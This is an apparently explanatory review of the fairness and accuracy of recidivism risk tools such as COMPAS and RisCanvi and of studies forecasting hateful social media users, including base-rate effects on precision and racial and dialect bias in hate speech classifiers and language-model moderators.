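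The safest rule is a single threshold for everyone. It would detain 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants, including 32% of the Black defendants and 14% of the white defendants who were not arrested for violence. For each of three fairness requirements, the researchers looked for the thresholds that met it, kept detention at 30% and prevented as much violent crime as possible. They repeated this on 100 random splits of the data:

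| Requirement | Share of detainees who are low risk | Increase in violent crime |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of earlier convictions | 10% | 4% |

"Low risk" here means that the single threshold would have released the person. Of 1,000 defendants, the court detains 300 under every rule. With equal false positive rates, 42 of the 300 would be low risk, and 42 riskier people would go free in their place. The 42 low-risk detainees would be white, because equalising the rates lowers the threshold for white defendants. If released defendants committed 100 violent crimes under the single threshold, they would commit about 107 under this rule.

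Those figures measure the distance from the best possible rule, and the New York bail study found that judges fall well short of it. So a court that switched from unaided judges to an accurate model with separate thresholds might reduce crime, though nobody has tested this in Broward County. The estimates count only crimes that led to an arrest.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggest ways to reduce the harm with smaller trade-offs while keeping a single threshold. A court could collect better information, raise the threshold for everyone, or supervise risky defendants instead of jailing them, so that each mistake does less harm.

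### Many models are equally accurate

The calculation above takes one model and varies its thresholds. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* argues that a developer may be able to reduce false positives without increasing false negatives by finding a different model. Reoffending is so hard to predict that many models make about the same number of mistakes, but on partly different people. Researchers call this model multiplicity. When the models disagree about the same person, they call it predictive multiplicity.

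Coston and colleagues used the Broward data to study models based only on age and number of earlier offences. They found the models with the smallest and largest racial gaps among all those whose prediction loss, a measure of error, was within 1% of COMPAS's.

| Gap between average Black and white scores | Smallest | Largest | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| All defendants | −0.060 | 0.120 | 0.194 |
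| Defendants who reoffended | 0.049 | 0.125 | 0.156 |
| Defendants who did not reoffend | 0.044 | 0.117 | 0.174 |

The gap among people who did not reoffend could fall from 17.4 points to 4.4 without a noticeable loss of performance, but it could not reach zero in either of the last two rows. Part of the improvement may come from the scale of the scores, since a model whose scores cluster in the middle will show smaller gaps than one that spreads people evenly across ten deciles. That would help explain why even the worst of the alternatives had a smaller gap than COMPAS.

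Less discriminatory alternatives matter in American discrimination law. As *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) explains for employment cases, the plaintiff first shows that a practice affects a protected group differently, and the employer can answer that the practice serves a legitimate business need. The plaintiff can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory practice that meets the same need and that the employer could have found without undue hardship. Since one more search might always turn up a better model, *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) proposes that a firm stop training new models once the likely further reduction in the gap is no longer worth the effort.

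The drawback is that how a person is treated may depend on which of several similarly accurate models an agency picks. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, measured this on ProPublica's data. For each person, they searched for a model that reversed the best model's prediction and was at most one percentage point less accurate. They found such a model for 44% of people when predicting rearrest of any kind, and for 72.9% of Black defendants and 37.2% of white defendants when predicting violent rearrest.

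A search for models that disagree will find more disagreement than is typical. But even in the typical case, *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) reports that for about 20% of people in the COMPAS data, two versions of a model retrained on different samples agree only half the time, which is no better than chance.

### RisCanvi: choosing the lowest of 78 scores

Catalonia has used RisCanvi since 2009 to inform decisions on parole, prison conditions and rehabilitation. It uses 43 facts about a prisoner, some fixed, such as age at first offence, and some that can change, such as education. An outside audit in 2024 found that it missed many reoffenders and had different false positive rates for Spanish nationals and foreigners.

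Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, tried to build a better model. Working with researchers at the Catalan justice department, they turned the legal definition of reoffending into a program and applied it to about 17,500 releases between 2010 and 2019, 17 times as many as in RisCanvi's training data. A person counted as a reoffender if they committed a new crime within five years and went back to prison for it. This is stricter than counting arrests, although a conviction still depends on the police catching the person.

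Their models are simple enough to calculate by hand. Each fact has a value of 0, 0.5 or 1, and the model multiplies it by a whole-number weight and adds up the results. No weight can be negative, so a prisoner who makes progress never gets a higher score for it. They first used a computer to search for the most accurate model of this form. Then, among models within 1% of its error, they searched for those with the smallest gaps in error rates between groups defined by age, sex and nationality. Searches from ten starting points produced 78 models.

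The 78 models used quite different weights, but two of them picked at random gave a person the same prediction 91% of the time. All 78 gave the same prediction for nearly 70% of people, and most of the disagreement concerned people close to the threshold. The 44% in the COMPAS data is more comparable to the remaining 30% or so of prisoners than to the 9% disagreement between random pairs. The 30% might have been higher if the researchers had searched, for each prisoner, for a model that gave a different prediction.

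When the models disagree, Singh and Castillo give each person the lowest score that any of them produces. If three models put someone two points above the threshold, one point below it and four points above it, the person counts as one point below. The tool therefore flags people only if all 78 models would. They reason that doubt should favour the prisoner, who cannot see the formula and has little chance of contesting it.

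They tested the rule on 1,881 people released in 2019, of whom 29% reoffended. The table also includes the simple model as it was before the search for smaller gaps, and CatBoost, a more complex model that the audit had recommended.

| | RisCanvi | CatBoost | Simple model | Lowest of 78 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71.5% | 63.6% | 64.6% | 71.2% |
| Balanced accuracy | 55.3% | 70.7% | 70.0% | 70.6% |
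| F1 score | 24.5 | 58.7 | 58.0 | 58.5 |
| False positive rate | 5.2% | 46.6% | 43.0% | 27.8% |
| False negative rate | 84.3% | 12.1% | 17.0% | 31.1% |
| Largest gap in false positive rates (points) | 7.5 | 11.4 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Largest gap in false negative rates (points) | 15.0 | 5.4 | 5.9 | 5.9 |

Balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of reoffenders and non-reoffenders that a model classifies correctly, improved greatly. So did the F1 score, which combines the positive predictive value with the share of reoffenders the model flags. Plain accuracy fell slightly, and a tool that flagged nobody would have had an accuracy of about 71%.

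The gap of 0.5 points would probably be larger on new data. On the training data, the lowest-score rule had a gap of 14.2 points in false positive rates, against 4.9 for RisCanvi. Even before any search for fairness, the simple model's gap fell from 30.1 points in training to 2.5 in the test, so something about the 2019 releases made the groups look more alike. The groups were also small. If women made up the same share of the test as of the whole dataset, there were about 70 of them, and a single changed prediction would move their false positive rate by more than two points.

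### Who bears the change?

About 545 of the 1,881 people reoffended and about 1,336 did not. The new rule missed about 170 of the reoffenders, compared with about 460 for RisCanvi, but it wrongly labelled about 370 of the others high-risk, compared with about 70. It identified about 290 more reoffenders and gave a high-risk label to nearly 300 more people who did not reoffend.

The new rule makes the groups' false positive rates nearly equal, but it raises the rate for every group. RisCanvi's false positive rate was 5.2% overall, with a largest gap of 7.5 points between groups, so no group's rate can have been above 12.7%. Under the new rule, no group's rate can be below 27.3%. Even for the group that RisCanvi wrongly flagged most often, the rate would more than double.

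Much of this comes from the new rule flagging more people, about 745 compared with about 155 under RisCanvi. Lowering RisCanvi's threshold would also have caught more reoffenders and wrongly flagged more people who did not reoffend. Singh and Castillo do not report an AUC or compare the tools at the same number of flags, so their figures do not show how much of the change comes from better prediction.

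The lowest-score rule favours prisoners. Compared with the simple model, it wrongly flags about 200 fewer people and misses about 77 more reoffenders. Singh and Castillo accept this added risk to public safety and argue that the institution should bear the uncertainty when the consequence is punishment.

A false positive from RisCanvi might lead to a place on a rehabilitation programme or a refusal of parole. Prosecutors have reportedly cited high RisCanvi scores to oppose release even after prison staff had reviewed the case and lowered the risk level, so a wrong flag could keep someone in prison longer.

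## How are future hateful users predicted, and how well?

A prison service scores people on a few dozen facts from a file or an interview. A social media company has far more information about each user, including every post and when it was written, the accounts the user follows and what moderators have removed. Researchers have used such records to identify users who spread hate, and several studies report an AUC well above the 0.7 or so that is usual for predicting reoffending. However, much of this research labels users by what they have already posted and does not predict future behaviour. The studies that do make predictions have mostly tested their models on samples in which the outcome was much more common than on a real platform.

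### Three tasks that share a name

Suppose that a user joins a platform in January and posts only harmless messages until April. By the end of June the account has 200 messages, and 12 of them attack immigrants. A researcher could train three kinds of model on accounts like this:

- A post classifier takes one message and decides whether it is hateful.
- An account classifier takes all 200 messages and decides whether this is a hateful user.
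- A forecasting model takes only what the user had done by the end of March and estimates the chance of a hateful post by the end of June.

Like COMPAS, the forecasting model predicts future behaviour, whereas post and account classifiers have to recognise hateful messages that already exist. Papers on all three tasks use the word "predict", because in machine learning any model output is a prediction.

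Post classifiers can also use information about the author. Chaudhry and Lease (2020), in *You Are What You Tweet*, gave a classifier the 20 latest tweets from the author's account along with the tweet to be classified. For one prolific user, this raised the share of tweets it classified correctly from 53% to 87%. Some of the 20 tweets may be newer than the tweet being classified, because they were the latest at the time of collection. Chaudhry and Lease acknowledge that in practice the 20 tweets should be older. *Author Profiling for Hate Speech Detection* (2019) describes a similar gain on 16,000 tweets from adding information about the author's online community. Both methods classify messages that have already been written.

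### How few studies forecast individual users

Ollagnier (2025), in *Before the Outrage*, reviewed 49 studies on predicting antisocial behaviour online, which includes hate speech, bullying and trolling. The review sorts them into five groups:

- Harm emergence: will a civil conversation turn abusive?
- Early harm detection: do the first few messages already show signs of abuse?
- Harm propagation: how far will a hateful post spread, and through whom?
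- Proactive moderation: is a draft or a new post risky enough to warn the user or alert a moderator?
- Behavioural risk: will this user post abuse, reoffend after a ban or move to a more extreme community?

Most studies in the review concern harm emergence or early detection. Fewer concern behavioural risk, the group that covers forecasts about a particular person, and the review's discussion cites only about six of these. Not all of them forecast what someone will do. One measures how severe the hate in a text is, and another tracks the severity of bullying within a conversation.

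More recent work also often makes predictions about conversations. *Toxicity Ahead* (2025) uses large language models to forecast whether a discussion on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, will turn toxic. Its method uses only the comments before the first toxic remark, so it does predict future toxicity, but for the discussion and not for individual participants. *Quantifying Feature Importance for Online Content Moderation* (2025) comes closer to predicting individual behaviour, because it forecasts how users' activity and toxicity will change after a moderator intervenes. It also cites research that forecasts who will evade a ban on Wikipedia and who will leave a platform after moderation.

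*Trajectories of Blocked Community Members* (2019) may be the nearest online equivalent of a reoffending study. It followed people after a community blocked them and found that those who had been more involved in the community were less likely to abandon it. The researchers used criminological theories of punishment to choose what to measure, but chose not to draw direct parallels between online and offline rule enforcement.

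### What goes into the models

User-level models use four main kinds of information. Text features describe a person's posts, including their insults, sentiment and readability. Activity features include posts per day and how many of them are replies. Network features record whom the person follows or retweets, and community features record which forums they use and how other people behave there. Of the studies in Ollagnier's review, 41 used the content of posts and 30 used the context, meaning where and with whom people interact.

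A forecast also needs a cut-off, after which the model receives no more information. Ollagnier calls a prediction "ex-ante" if the model makes it before the post or interaction goes online, and "peeking" if the model also gets the first few reactions. For forecasts about users, the cut-off might be the tenth post or the day before the person joins a certain forum.

Scores also depend on how researchers split tweets between the training and test data. In one widely used set of hateful tweets, a single user wrote 96% of the racist ones, according to Chaudhry and Lease. If some of a user's tweets are in the training data and others in the test data, a model can score well by learning that person's habits. Chaudhry and Lease tested a classifier that had no access to authors' histories. Its F1 score for sexist tweets fell from 70.7 to 37.8 when they kept all of each user's tweets in either the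 training or the test data.

The F1 score combines precision (the positive predictive value) and recall (the share of true cases that the model flags).

### The first forecasts: who will be banned?

Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec (2015) made an early forecast of this kind in *Antisocial Behavior in Online Discussion Communities*. Disqus, a company that runs comment sections, gave them 18 months of complete records from CNN, the political site Breitbart and the gaming site IGN, covering 1.7 million users and nearly 40 million posts.

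The researchers trained a model to predict, from a user's first ten posts, whether moderators would permanently ban them. On CNN's website, a typical user whom moderators later banned wrote 264 posts, while the average user wrote 22. To keep the model from simply picking out the most active users, the researchers paired each banned user with a similarly active one who was never banned.

The average AUC across the three sites was 0.82, and 74% of predictions were right, compared with 50% for guessing. With only five posts the AUC was still 0.80. Models trained on one site and tested on another averaged 0.74, so some of what they learned applied elsewhere.

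The text of users' posts was the weakest predictor. On CNN, text features alone gave an AUC of 0.62. Adding users' activity raised it to 0.73, adding other users' votes, replies and complaints raised it to 0.83, and adding moderators' deletions raised it to 0.84.

The model caught 99% of the banned users who had more than half of their posts deleted, but only 41% of the other banned users. The forecast added little for the first group, because moderators were already removing most of their posts.

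A ban partly reflects how patient the moderators are. Cheng and colleagues found that, among posts of similar quality by users who were later banned, moderators were more likely to delete those written late in a user's time on the site than those written early. If moderators are less patient with some groups than with others, the model will learn that too. Harsh treatment may also change behaviour. Among users whose first five posts were of similar quality, those who had at least four deleted went on to write worse posts than those who had at most one deleted.

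### Labelling accounts on Twitter and Gab

Several of the best-known later studies labelled accounts instead of forecasting future behaviour. For *Characterizing and Detecting Hateful Users on Twitter*, Ribeiro, Calais and colleagues (2018) collected 100,386 accounts and up to 200 tweets from each in October 2017. Few accounts in a random sample would be hateful, so the researchers started from users of 23 expressions common among hate groups, such as "white genocide". They then sampled accounts at various distances from those users in the retweet network. Crowd workers read 4,972 profiles and judged 544 hateful.

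A model based mainly on the words in the tweets had an AUC of 0.88. A model that also used each account's neighbours in the retweet network reached 0.95, because 41% of the hateful users' retweets were of other hateful users. Hateful users used fewer words related to hate and anger than other users, so searching for angry vocabulary would have missed many of them.

The same paper includes a second task closer to forecasting. Ribeiro and colleagues checked which of the 100,386 accounts Twitter had suspended by mid-January 2018, and tried to identify them from the October data. The network model had an AUC of 0.93, and the other models reached at most 0.89. But suspension is a poor measure of hate. Most suspensions are for spam, although Ribeiro and colleagues argue that spammers rarely appear in a retweet network. Twitter had also suspended only 18% of the accounts that the crowd workers had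 judged hateful, compared with 0.9% of those they had judged normal.

In 2021, PAN, a series of text-analysis competitions, set 66 teams the task of finding "hate speech spreaders" on Twitter (Rangel, De La Peña Sarracén and colleagues, 2021, *Profiling Hate Speech Spreaders on Twitter Task at PAN 2021*). The organisers looked for likely haters by searching for hateful words and by following the networks of known haters, then read their tweets. They counted anyone with more than ten hateful tweets as a spreader. The final data had 200 tweets from each of 300 English-language and 300 Spanish-language accounts, and half of the accounts in each language were spreaders.

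The organisers say the aim is to identify people who have shared hate in the past, as a first step towards prevention. Even this was hard, and the best entries classified 75% of the English accounts and 85% of the Spanish ones correctly. A simple method that counted short sequences of letters was right for 69% and 83%. The test had only 100 accounts per language, so the margin of error on the English result is about eight points either way. Across all entries, the teams wrongly flagged 39% of the English non-spreaders and 28% of the Spanish ones. Rangel and colleagues conclude that automatic identification is feasible "with high precision", which is hard to reconcile with those error rates, although they warn that false positives could have legal and ethical consequences.

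Das, Saha and colleagues (2021), in *You too Brutus! Trapping Hateful Users in Social Media*, studied Gab, a social network with very little moderation. Two annotators read users' posts and labelled 423 users hateful and 375 not hateful. The best model combined each person's posts with the network of followers. Its macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two groups, was 0.79 when the model was trained on 5% of the labelled accounts and 0.83 when it was trained on 80%.

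To measure how much the network contributed, Das and colleagues replaced the model's summary of hateful users' posts with an average summary of non-hateful users' posts and left their connections unchanged. The model still flagged 51% of the hateful users it had caught before, so for these users their connections were enough, whatever they had written. This helps catch people who avoid obvious slurs, but it also risks flagging people who follow hateful accounts for other reasons, such as journalists. When Das and colleagues trained the model on Gab and tested it on Ribeiro's Twitter accounts, only 58% of its flags were right and it found half of the hateful users.

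They then used the model to label users in monthly snapshots of Gab from October 2016 to June 2018. Once the model had flagged someone, that person counted as hateful in every later month. The paper says that the possibility of a hateful user reforming can be "safely ruled out" on a platform like Gab, but gives no evidence for this. Das and colleagues checked ten of the flagged users by hand and found that eight were hateful.

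*Hate begets Hate* (Mathew, Illendula and colleagues, 2019), an earlier study of Gab, gave each user a monthly hate score based on a list of hateful words and the user's connections. People who joined later became hateful faster than those who had joined earlier. The study described these changes and did not try to predict them, but a model trained on the earliest users would probably have underestimated how quickly newcomers became hateful. Ollagnier warns more generally that researchers train and test most models on fixed datasets, and that the models become less accurate as slang and habits change.

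### Predicting behaviour in a community new to the user

Paz-Ruza, Alonso-Betanzos and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Combatting Toxicity in Health-related Online Discussions through Machine Learning*, tried to predict how a person would behave in a forum where the model had no record of them. They suggested that a platform could use these predictions to avoid recommending forums to users who are likely to be abusive there.

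The data consisted of comments posted across Reddit in the first half of 2021 by people who commented on its coronavirus forum that March. Reddit is divided into forums called subreddits, and the data contained 175,531 pairs of a user and a subreddit. An existing language model, Detoxify, scored each comment for toxicity. A pair counted as toxic if its comments scored above 0.5 on average, which was true of 9.7% of pairs.

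The method, matrix factorisation, is common in film recommendation. The model learns a list of numbers for each user and another for each subreddit. To make a prediction, it multiplies the two lists item by item, adds up the results and converts the total into a value between 0 and 1:

predicted toxicity = 1 / (1 + e^(−total))

If the lists had only two numbers each, instead of the 128 in the real model, a user with (2, −1) and a subreddit with (1, 0.5) would give a total of 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 and a predicted toxicity of 0.82. The same user in a subreddit with (−1, 1) would give a total of −3 and a predicted toxicity of 0.05. The model can therefore predict that the same person will be abusive in one subreddit and polite in another.

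On pairs held back from training, the model caught 84.9% of the toxic ones and wrongly flagged 19.0% of the others. In the test data, where 14% of the pairs were toxic, about 42% of the flags were correct. In the full data, where 9.7% of the pairs were toxic, about 32% would be correct.

The test was also easier than a real forecast. The held-back pairs were not later in time than the others, so the model could learn from what a user did in June to "predict" what the same user did in February. The researchers put a toxic pair into the test only if the user had at least one other toxic pair, which stayed in the training data. A rule that flagged every user with a toxic pair in the training data would therefore have caught every toxic pair in the test, although it would also have flagged many harmless ones. Paz-Ruza and colleagues compared their model only with weaker rules, such as flagging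 users at random in proportion to their past toxicity, which caught 24%. Their results are evidence that people who are abusive in one forum are often abusive in others, but the test could not show whether the model can anticipate someone's first abusive comments.

### Who would join r/incels?

In *The Radicalization Pipeline*, Bertani, Ratkiewicz and colleagues (2026) tried to identify future members of r/incels from what they did elsewhere on Reddit before their first post in the subreddit. r/incels was for "involuntary celibates", many of whom blamed women for their lack of relationships. Reddit banned it in November 2017 under its policy on content that calls for violence.

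The researchers counted users as joiners only if they had written at least one post in r/incels and had commented there in at least five different months, with four or more comments in each of those months. That left 195 joiners. The comparison group was 293,098 users who never took part in r/incels but had commented in places where future joiners were active.

The model used five kinds of feature:

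- the toxicity and sentiment of the user's own comments;
- the toxicity and sentiment of the comments that came before theirs in the same thread;
- facts about the discussion, such as how many people had commented before them;
- activity, such as the number of comments, the likes they received and the number of subreddits the user visited;
- words typical of incel forums.

With only 195 joiners among so many users, a model could be right more than 99.9% of the time by predicting that nobody would join. To avoid this, Bertani and colleagues built ten datasets, each with as many non-joiners as joiners. They compared five types of model, training each on four fifths of a dataset and testing it on the rest. The best was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It had a precision of 0.913, a recall of 0.887 and an AUC of 0.951.

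When the model used one kind of feature at a time, it reached its highest AUC, 0.917, with the toxicity and sentiment of other people's comments. The user's own toxicity and sentiment gave 0.904. As on Gab, information about the people around a user was at least as predictive as what the user wrote.

### Why fewer than 1% of the flags would be right

The precision of 0.913 comes from the balanced datasets, where half of the users were future joiners. Estimating how the model would perform among all the users in the study requires the false positive rate, which the paper does not report but which can be calculated from the precision and recall. With a recall of 0.887, the model flags about 173 of the 195 joiners in a balanced dataset. If those 173 are 91.3% of all the people flagged, the model also flags about 16.5 non-joiners on average. That gives a false positive rate of 8.5% among the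 195 non-joiners, the same figure that Chouldechova's identity gives for a base rate of 50%.

The recall and the false positive rate do not depend on how many non-joiners there are, so they can be applied to all 293,098:

| | Balanced dataset | All users in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Future joiners | 195 | 195 |
| Non-joiners | 195 | 293,098 |
| Joiners flagged | 173 | 173 |
| Non-joiners flagged | 16.5 | about 24,800 |
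| Share of flags that are right | 91.3% | 0.7% |

The model would flag about 25,000 people to find 173 future incel users, so around 143 out of every 144 flags would be wrong. The abstract's claim that researchers can identify these users "with high accuracy" holds only for a population in which half the users go on to join. If 10% were future joiners, about 54% of the flags would be right, and if 1% were, fewer than 10% would be.

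The AUC of 0.951 does not change with the base rate and is easy to misread. On average, a joiner outranks 95.1% of non-joiners, but the other 4.9% are about 14,000 people.

The 0.7% is uncertain. Joiners would be rarer across the whole of Reddit, because the non-joiners came from 281 subreddits that future joiners had used. But the strict definition left out people who took part in r/incels only occasionally, and a platform might want to find them too. If there were ten times as many joiners and the model caught the same share of them, about 6.5% of the flags would be correct.

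A stricter threshold might help, but for the model to still find 173 joiners and be right in half of its flags, it could wrongly flag only about one in 1,700 non-joiners. The published test included too few non-joiners to show whether any threshold achieves this. The ten datasets together contained at most 1,950, among whom that error rate would produce about one false alarm. Bertani and colleagues could have tested this by running the finished model on the non-joiners they left out, more than 99% of the total.

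Forecasts of more common outcomes suffer less from this. The average accuracy and F1 score that Cheng and colleagues report imply that their model caught about 64% of future banned users and wrongly flagged about 16% of the others. On CNN, where moderators banned 3.3% of users, about one in eight flagged users would have gone on to be banned. The true figure might be somewhat higher, because the comparison users were unusually active and so harder to tell apart from the banned ones.

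### Heavy users and passers-by

Even the 8.5% may be too optimistic, because the joiners and non-joiners differed in ways unrelated to incel ideas. The researchers included only joiners who were active in r/incels for at least five months, which selected for persistent commenters. Before and after joining, they wrote about 2,800 posts and comments each across Reddit, while the 293,098 non-joiners contributed 605,922 comments to the data, or about two each.

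The researchers also collected the two groups' comments differently. They took the joiners' comments from 5,009 subreddits, but the non-joiners' comments from only 1,595 threads. A non-joiner who wrote hundreds of comments elsewhere on Reddit could therefore appear to have written only two. The number of comments and the number of subreddits were both inputs to the model, so it may partly have learned to tell heavy users with full histories from occasional commenters with partial ones. Activity features alone gave an AUC of 0.85.

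Other features could pick up the same difference. The list of incel vocabulary includes ordinary words that have a special meaning in those forums, such as "toilet" and "rice". If the model records whether a person has ever used such a word, someone with hundreds of comments is far more likely to have done so than someone with two, even if they only used it in its ordinary sense. Average toxicity is also much less stable over two comments than over hundreds.

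Cheng and colleagues dealt with this problem by matching users on how much and how often they posted. When they instead compared users who were later banned with everybody else, the AUC rose from 0.82 to 0.87. The difference might be larger for r/incels, where the gap in recorded activity is much wider, but nobody has repeated the analysis with matched users.

Joining r/incels is also not the same as posting hate. After users first contributed there, their posts and comments became more toxic on average, and a larger share of their posts contained hate speech. But a smaller share of their comments did, and comments made up 95% of what they wrote.

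## Where does group bias enter a prediction of online hate?

To forecast which accounts will post hate, a platform must rely on earlier judgements about posts. Annotators label example posts, a classifier learns from the labels, moderators remove posts, and users complain about them. The forecasting model then turns these records into a score for each user. Any of these steps can make one group's ordinary speech look more suspicious than another's, and adding up many posts can make a small gap much larger.

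### What annotators called offensive

In 2019 two research teams showed that hate classifiers trained on the most commonly used sets of tweets penalised African American English, a dialect used by many Black Americans and some other people.

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) used the wording of tweets in two collections labelled by crowd workers to estimate how likely each tweet was to be in African American English. The more likely a tweet was to be in this dialect, the more often workers had labelled it offensive or abusive. The researchers then trained a classifier on each collection and counted its false positives, treating the workers' labels as correct.

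| Label the classifier wrongly gave | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| First collection: offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| First collection: hate speech | 0.8% | 3.8% |
| Second collection: abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Second collection: hateful | 1.7% | 0.8% |

Which group faces more errors depends on which labels a platform acts on. If a platform had used the first classifier to remove only "hate speech", it would have made more mistakes about white-aligned tweets. If it had also removed "offensive" tweets, it would have taken down nearly half of the inoffensive ones in African American English. The classifier would make far fewer errors on ordinary conversation, because the first collection came from a search for terms in a hate speech lexicon, and workers labelled 77% of it offensive.

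The true gap may be wider than the one in the table. If workers labelled a friendly greeting offensive and the classifier agreed, that counts as a correct answer. This is the kind of label bias found in arrest records, and an experiment by Sap and colleagues supports the suspicion that it affects tweet labels too. Workers who saw only the text answered "yes" 42.5% of the time when asked whether a tweet in the dialect could offend anyone. The figure fell to 33.1% when the instructions pointed out the likely dialect, and to 30.1% when they asked workers to consider the author's likely race. Some of that drop may come from workers not wanting to seem prejudiced.

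Three quarters of the workers were white, but changing the racial mix might not help much. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that annotators' race made no difference to how toxic they considered African American English. However, annotators who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs rated it as more toxic and anti-Black language as less toxic, so their labels would both penalise Black users and leave them unprotected.

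In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) tested whether the problem was limited to one dataset. They trained a simple classifier on each of five labelled collections, then ran all five on tweets by two sets of users, one whose language was strongly associated with Black neighbourhoods and one with white neighbourhoods. One classifier labelled 4.9% of the Black-aligned tweets and 1.9% of the white-aligned tweets as hate speech. For another, the figures were 11.1% and 6.1%. Only one of the eleven comparisons went significantly the other way. In that one, the classifier applied a "racism" label to 0.1% of Black-aligned and 0.3% of white-aligned tweets.

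Nobody had read these tweets, so the figures show unequal flagging but not whether the errors were unequal. Part of the gap comes from particular words. One reclaimed slur appeared in 2.25% of the Black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of the white-aligned ones. When Davidson and colleagues compared only tweets containing the same word, most of the gaps shrank but did not disappear.

The gap is also smaller between races than between dialects. Sap and colleagues ran the first classifier on 5.4 million tweets from survey participants who had stated their race. It labelled about 20% of Black participants' tweets offensive, against 13.5% of white participants' tweets. The ratio is 1.5, compared with 2.1 between the dialects, presumably because Black users do not write every tweet in African American English.

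### Reclaimed slurs, counter-speech and accounts of racism

Platforms can now ask a large language model to judge a post against a written policy, without training it on those old collections, but the errors remain. *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* (2026) measured how often current models labelled harmless posts as hate speech, depending on which group the post mentioned. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, mislabelled 61% of the harmless posts about African people, 58% of those about Islam and 14% of those about women. Across all eight groups, it mislabelled 56 of 137 harmless posts, or 41%.

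A more detailed playbook, with instructions for deciding hard cases, cut this to 23 of 137, or 17%. The model's F1 score also rose from 72 to 77, so in this test reducing false positives did not worsen overall detection. The same playbook improved a Chinese model, GLM-5.2. But the first model still flagged about a third of the harmless posts about African people, and each group had so few posts that a handful of different answers would change the percentages considerably.

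Most of the hard cases involve people who use hateful words without expressing hate. A gay man may call himself queer with pride, and someone may quote a slur to condemn it. HateCheck, a set of test sentences published in 2021, includes such cases alongside hateful ones. The four systems first tested on it correctly classified only 18% to 40% of the harmless reclaimed slurs.

Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, ran newer systems on HateCheck and its versions in ten other languages. They counted how many harmless look-alikes each system flagged and how many hateful statements it missed when these contained no slur, profanity or explicit insult. Three of the systems were guard models, language models built to screen text for safety. The smallest flagged about 65% of the counter-speech and 52% of the reclaimed slurs. Results for three of the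 eleven languages show how uneven the service was:

| | Harmless flagged: English | Arabic | Romanised Hindi | Hate missed: English | Arabic | Romanised Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, small | 41% | 43% | 23% | 15% | 50% | 72% |
| Qwen3Guard, large | 26% | 29% | 20% | 9% | 63% | 77% |
| PolyGuard | 61% | 69% | 57% | 1% | 16% | 40% |

The larger Qwen3Guard was clearly better than the small one at separating hate from harmless posts that resemble it in nine languages, but hardly better in Arabic and no better in Hindi written in Latin letters. In that form of Hindi, the larger model flagged just 20% of harmless posts but missed 77% of the hateful ones. An auditor who checked only false positives would therefore wrongly conclude that it treated these writers best.

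These figures exaggerate how often the systems fail in everyday use, because the test uses deliberately difficult sentences and the guard models were built to screen requests to chatbots. Two of the three researchers work for a company that builds competing technology. The comparison between languages is more informative than the error rates, because the native speakers who checked the Arabic and Hindi sentences judged those sentences far more accurately than any of the guard models did.

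Moderation algorithms can also flag people for describing racism they have experienced. In a field study of real posts from a neighbourhood social network, five widely used algorithms, including recent large language models, disproportionately flagged such posts as toxic, and so did other users. A person who reports a racist insult usually has to repeat or describe it, so a system that reacts to the words will flag the victim's post.

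Automated moderation also misses hate against some groups. *Watching the Watchers* (2024), an audit of cloud moderation services, found that most of them often missed hate against disabled, Asian and Latino people. All of them also over-moderated speech about people of colour and LGBTQ+ people, though these effects looked fairly small. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) tested language models on identical sentences that named different groups. Two of the models missed hateful statements about women more often than the same statements about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points.

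### The verdict depends on the system

A platform's choice of classifier affects whose posts it flags. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) put 125 groups into the same sentence templates and ran the resulting 1.3 million-plus sentences through seven systems. Across the systems, the average score for hateful sentences about Christians ranged from 0.59 to 0.97, while the average for the same sentences about "woke people" ranged from 0.42 to 0.94.

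These scores overstate the disagreement, because companies use different scales. Mistral's moderation service seemed to flag anything above 0.63 and OpenAI's anything above 0.40, so OpenAI's would probably flag a score of 0.5 and Mistral's would not. The models are also at least a generation old. The disagreement about slurs is harder to dismiss. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored sentences of the form "All [slur] are great people", with slurs for Black people, between 0.86 and 1.00, while OpenAI's service scored them between 0.02 and 0.14.

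Fasching and Lelkes treat such sentences as implicit hate. They probably are when a stranger writes them, but they might be affectionate when a member of the group does, and the text alone is not enough to tell which. Claude's approach would wrongly flag more people who have reclaimed a slur, while OpenAI's would miss more insults.

Giving the classifier information about the speaker to correct this can introduce a new bias. In *Who Speaks Matters*, Malik, Sharma and colleagues (2025) added markers of the speaker's identity to posts and counted how often language models' classifications changed. The rate of change varied with the speaker's ethnicity, and larger models were more consistent.

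Much of the research on these biases relies on Perspective API, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores how toxic a text is. In one example from Sap and colleagues, it gave "What's up, bro!" a toxicity score of 7% and the equivalent greeting in African American English a score of 90%. Jigsaw has retrained the model without announcing it, which changed the results of studies that used it. According to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw will close the service after 31 December 2026 and will not directly help users move to another tool. After that, nobody outside the company will be able to check an earlier finding by running new text through Perspective.

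### What enforcement records leave out

Researchers often train account-level models on a platform's actions, such as removing posts or suspending users, but records of these actions are a poor measure of hate. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, had native speakers of eight languages label 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022, and checked the tweets again five months later. By then, Twitter or the users themselves had removed only 20.4% of the hateful tweets, and Twitter had suspended 8.4% of the users who posted them.

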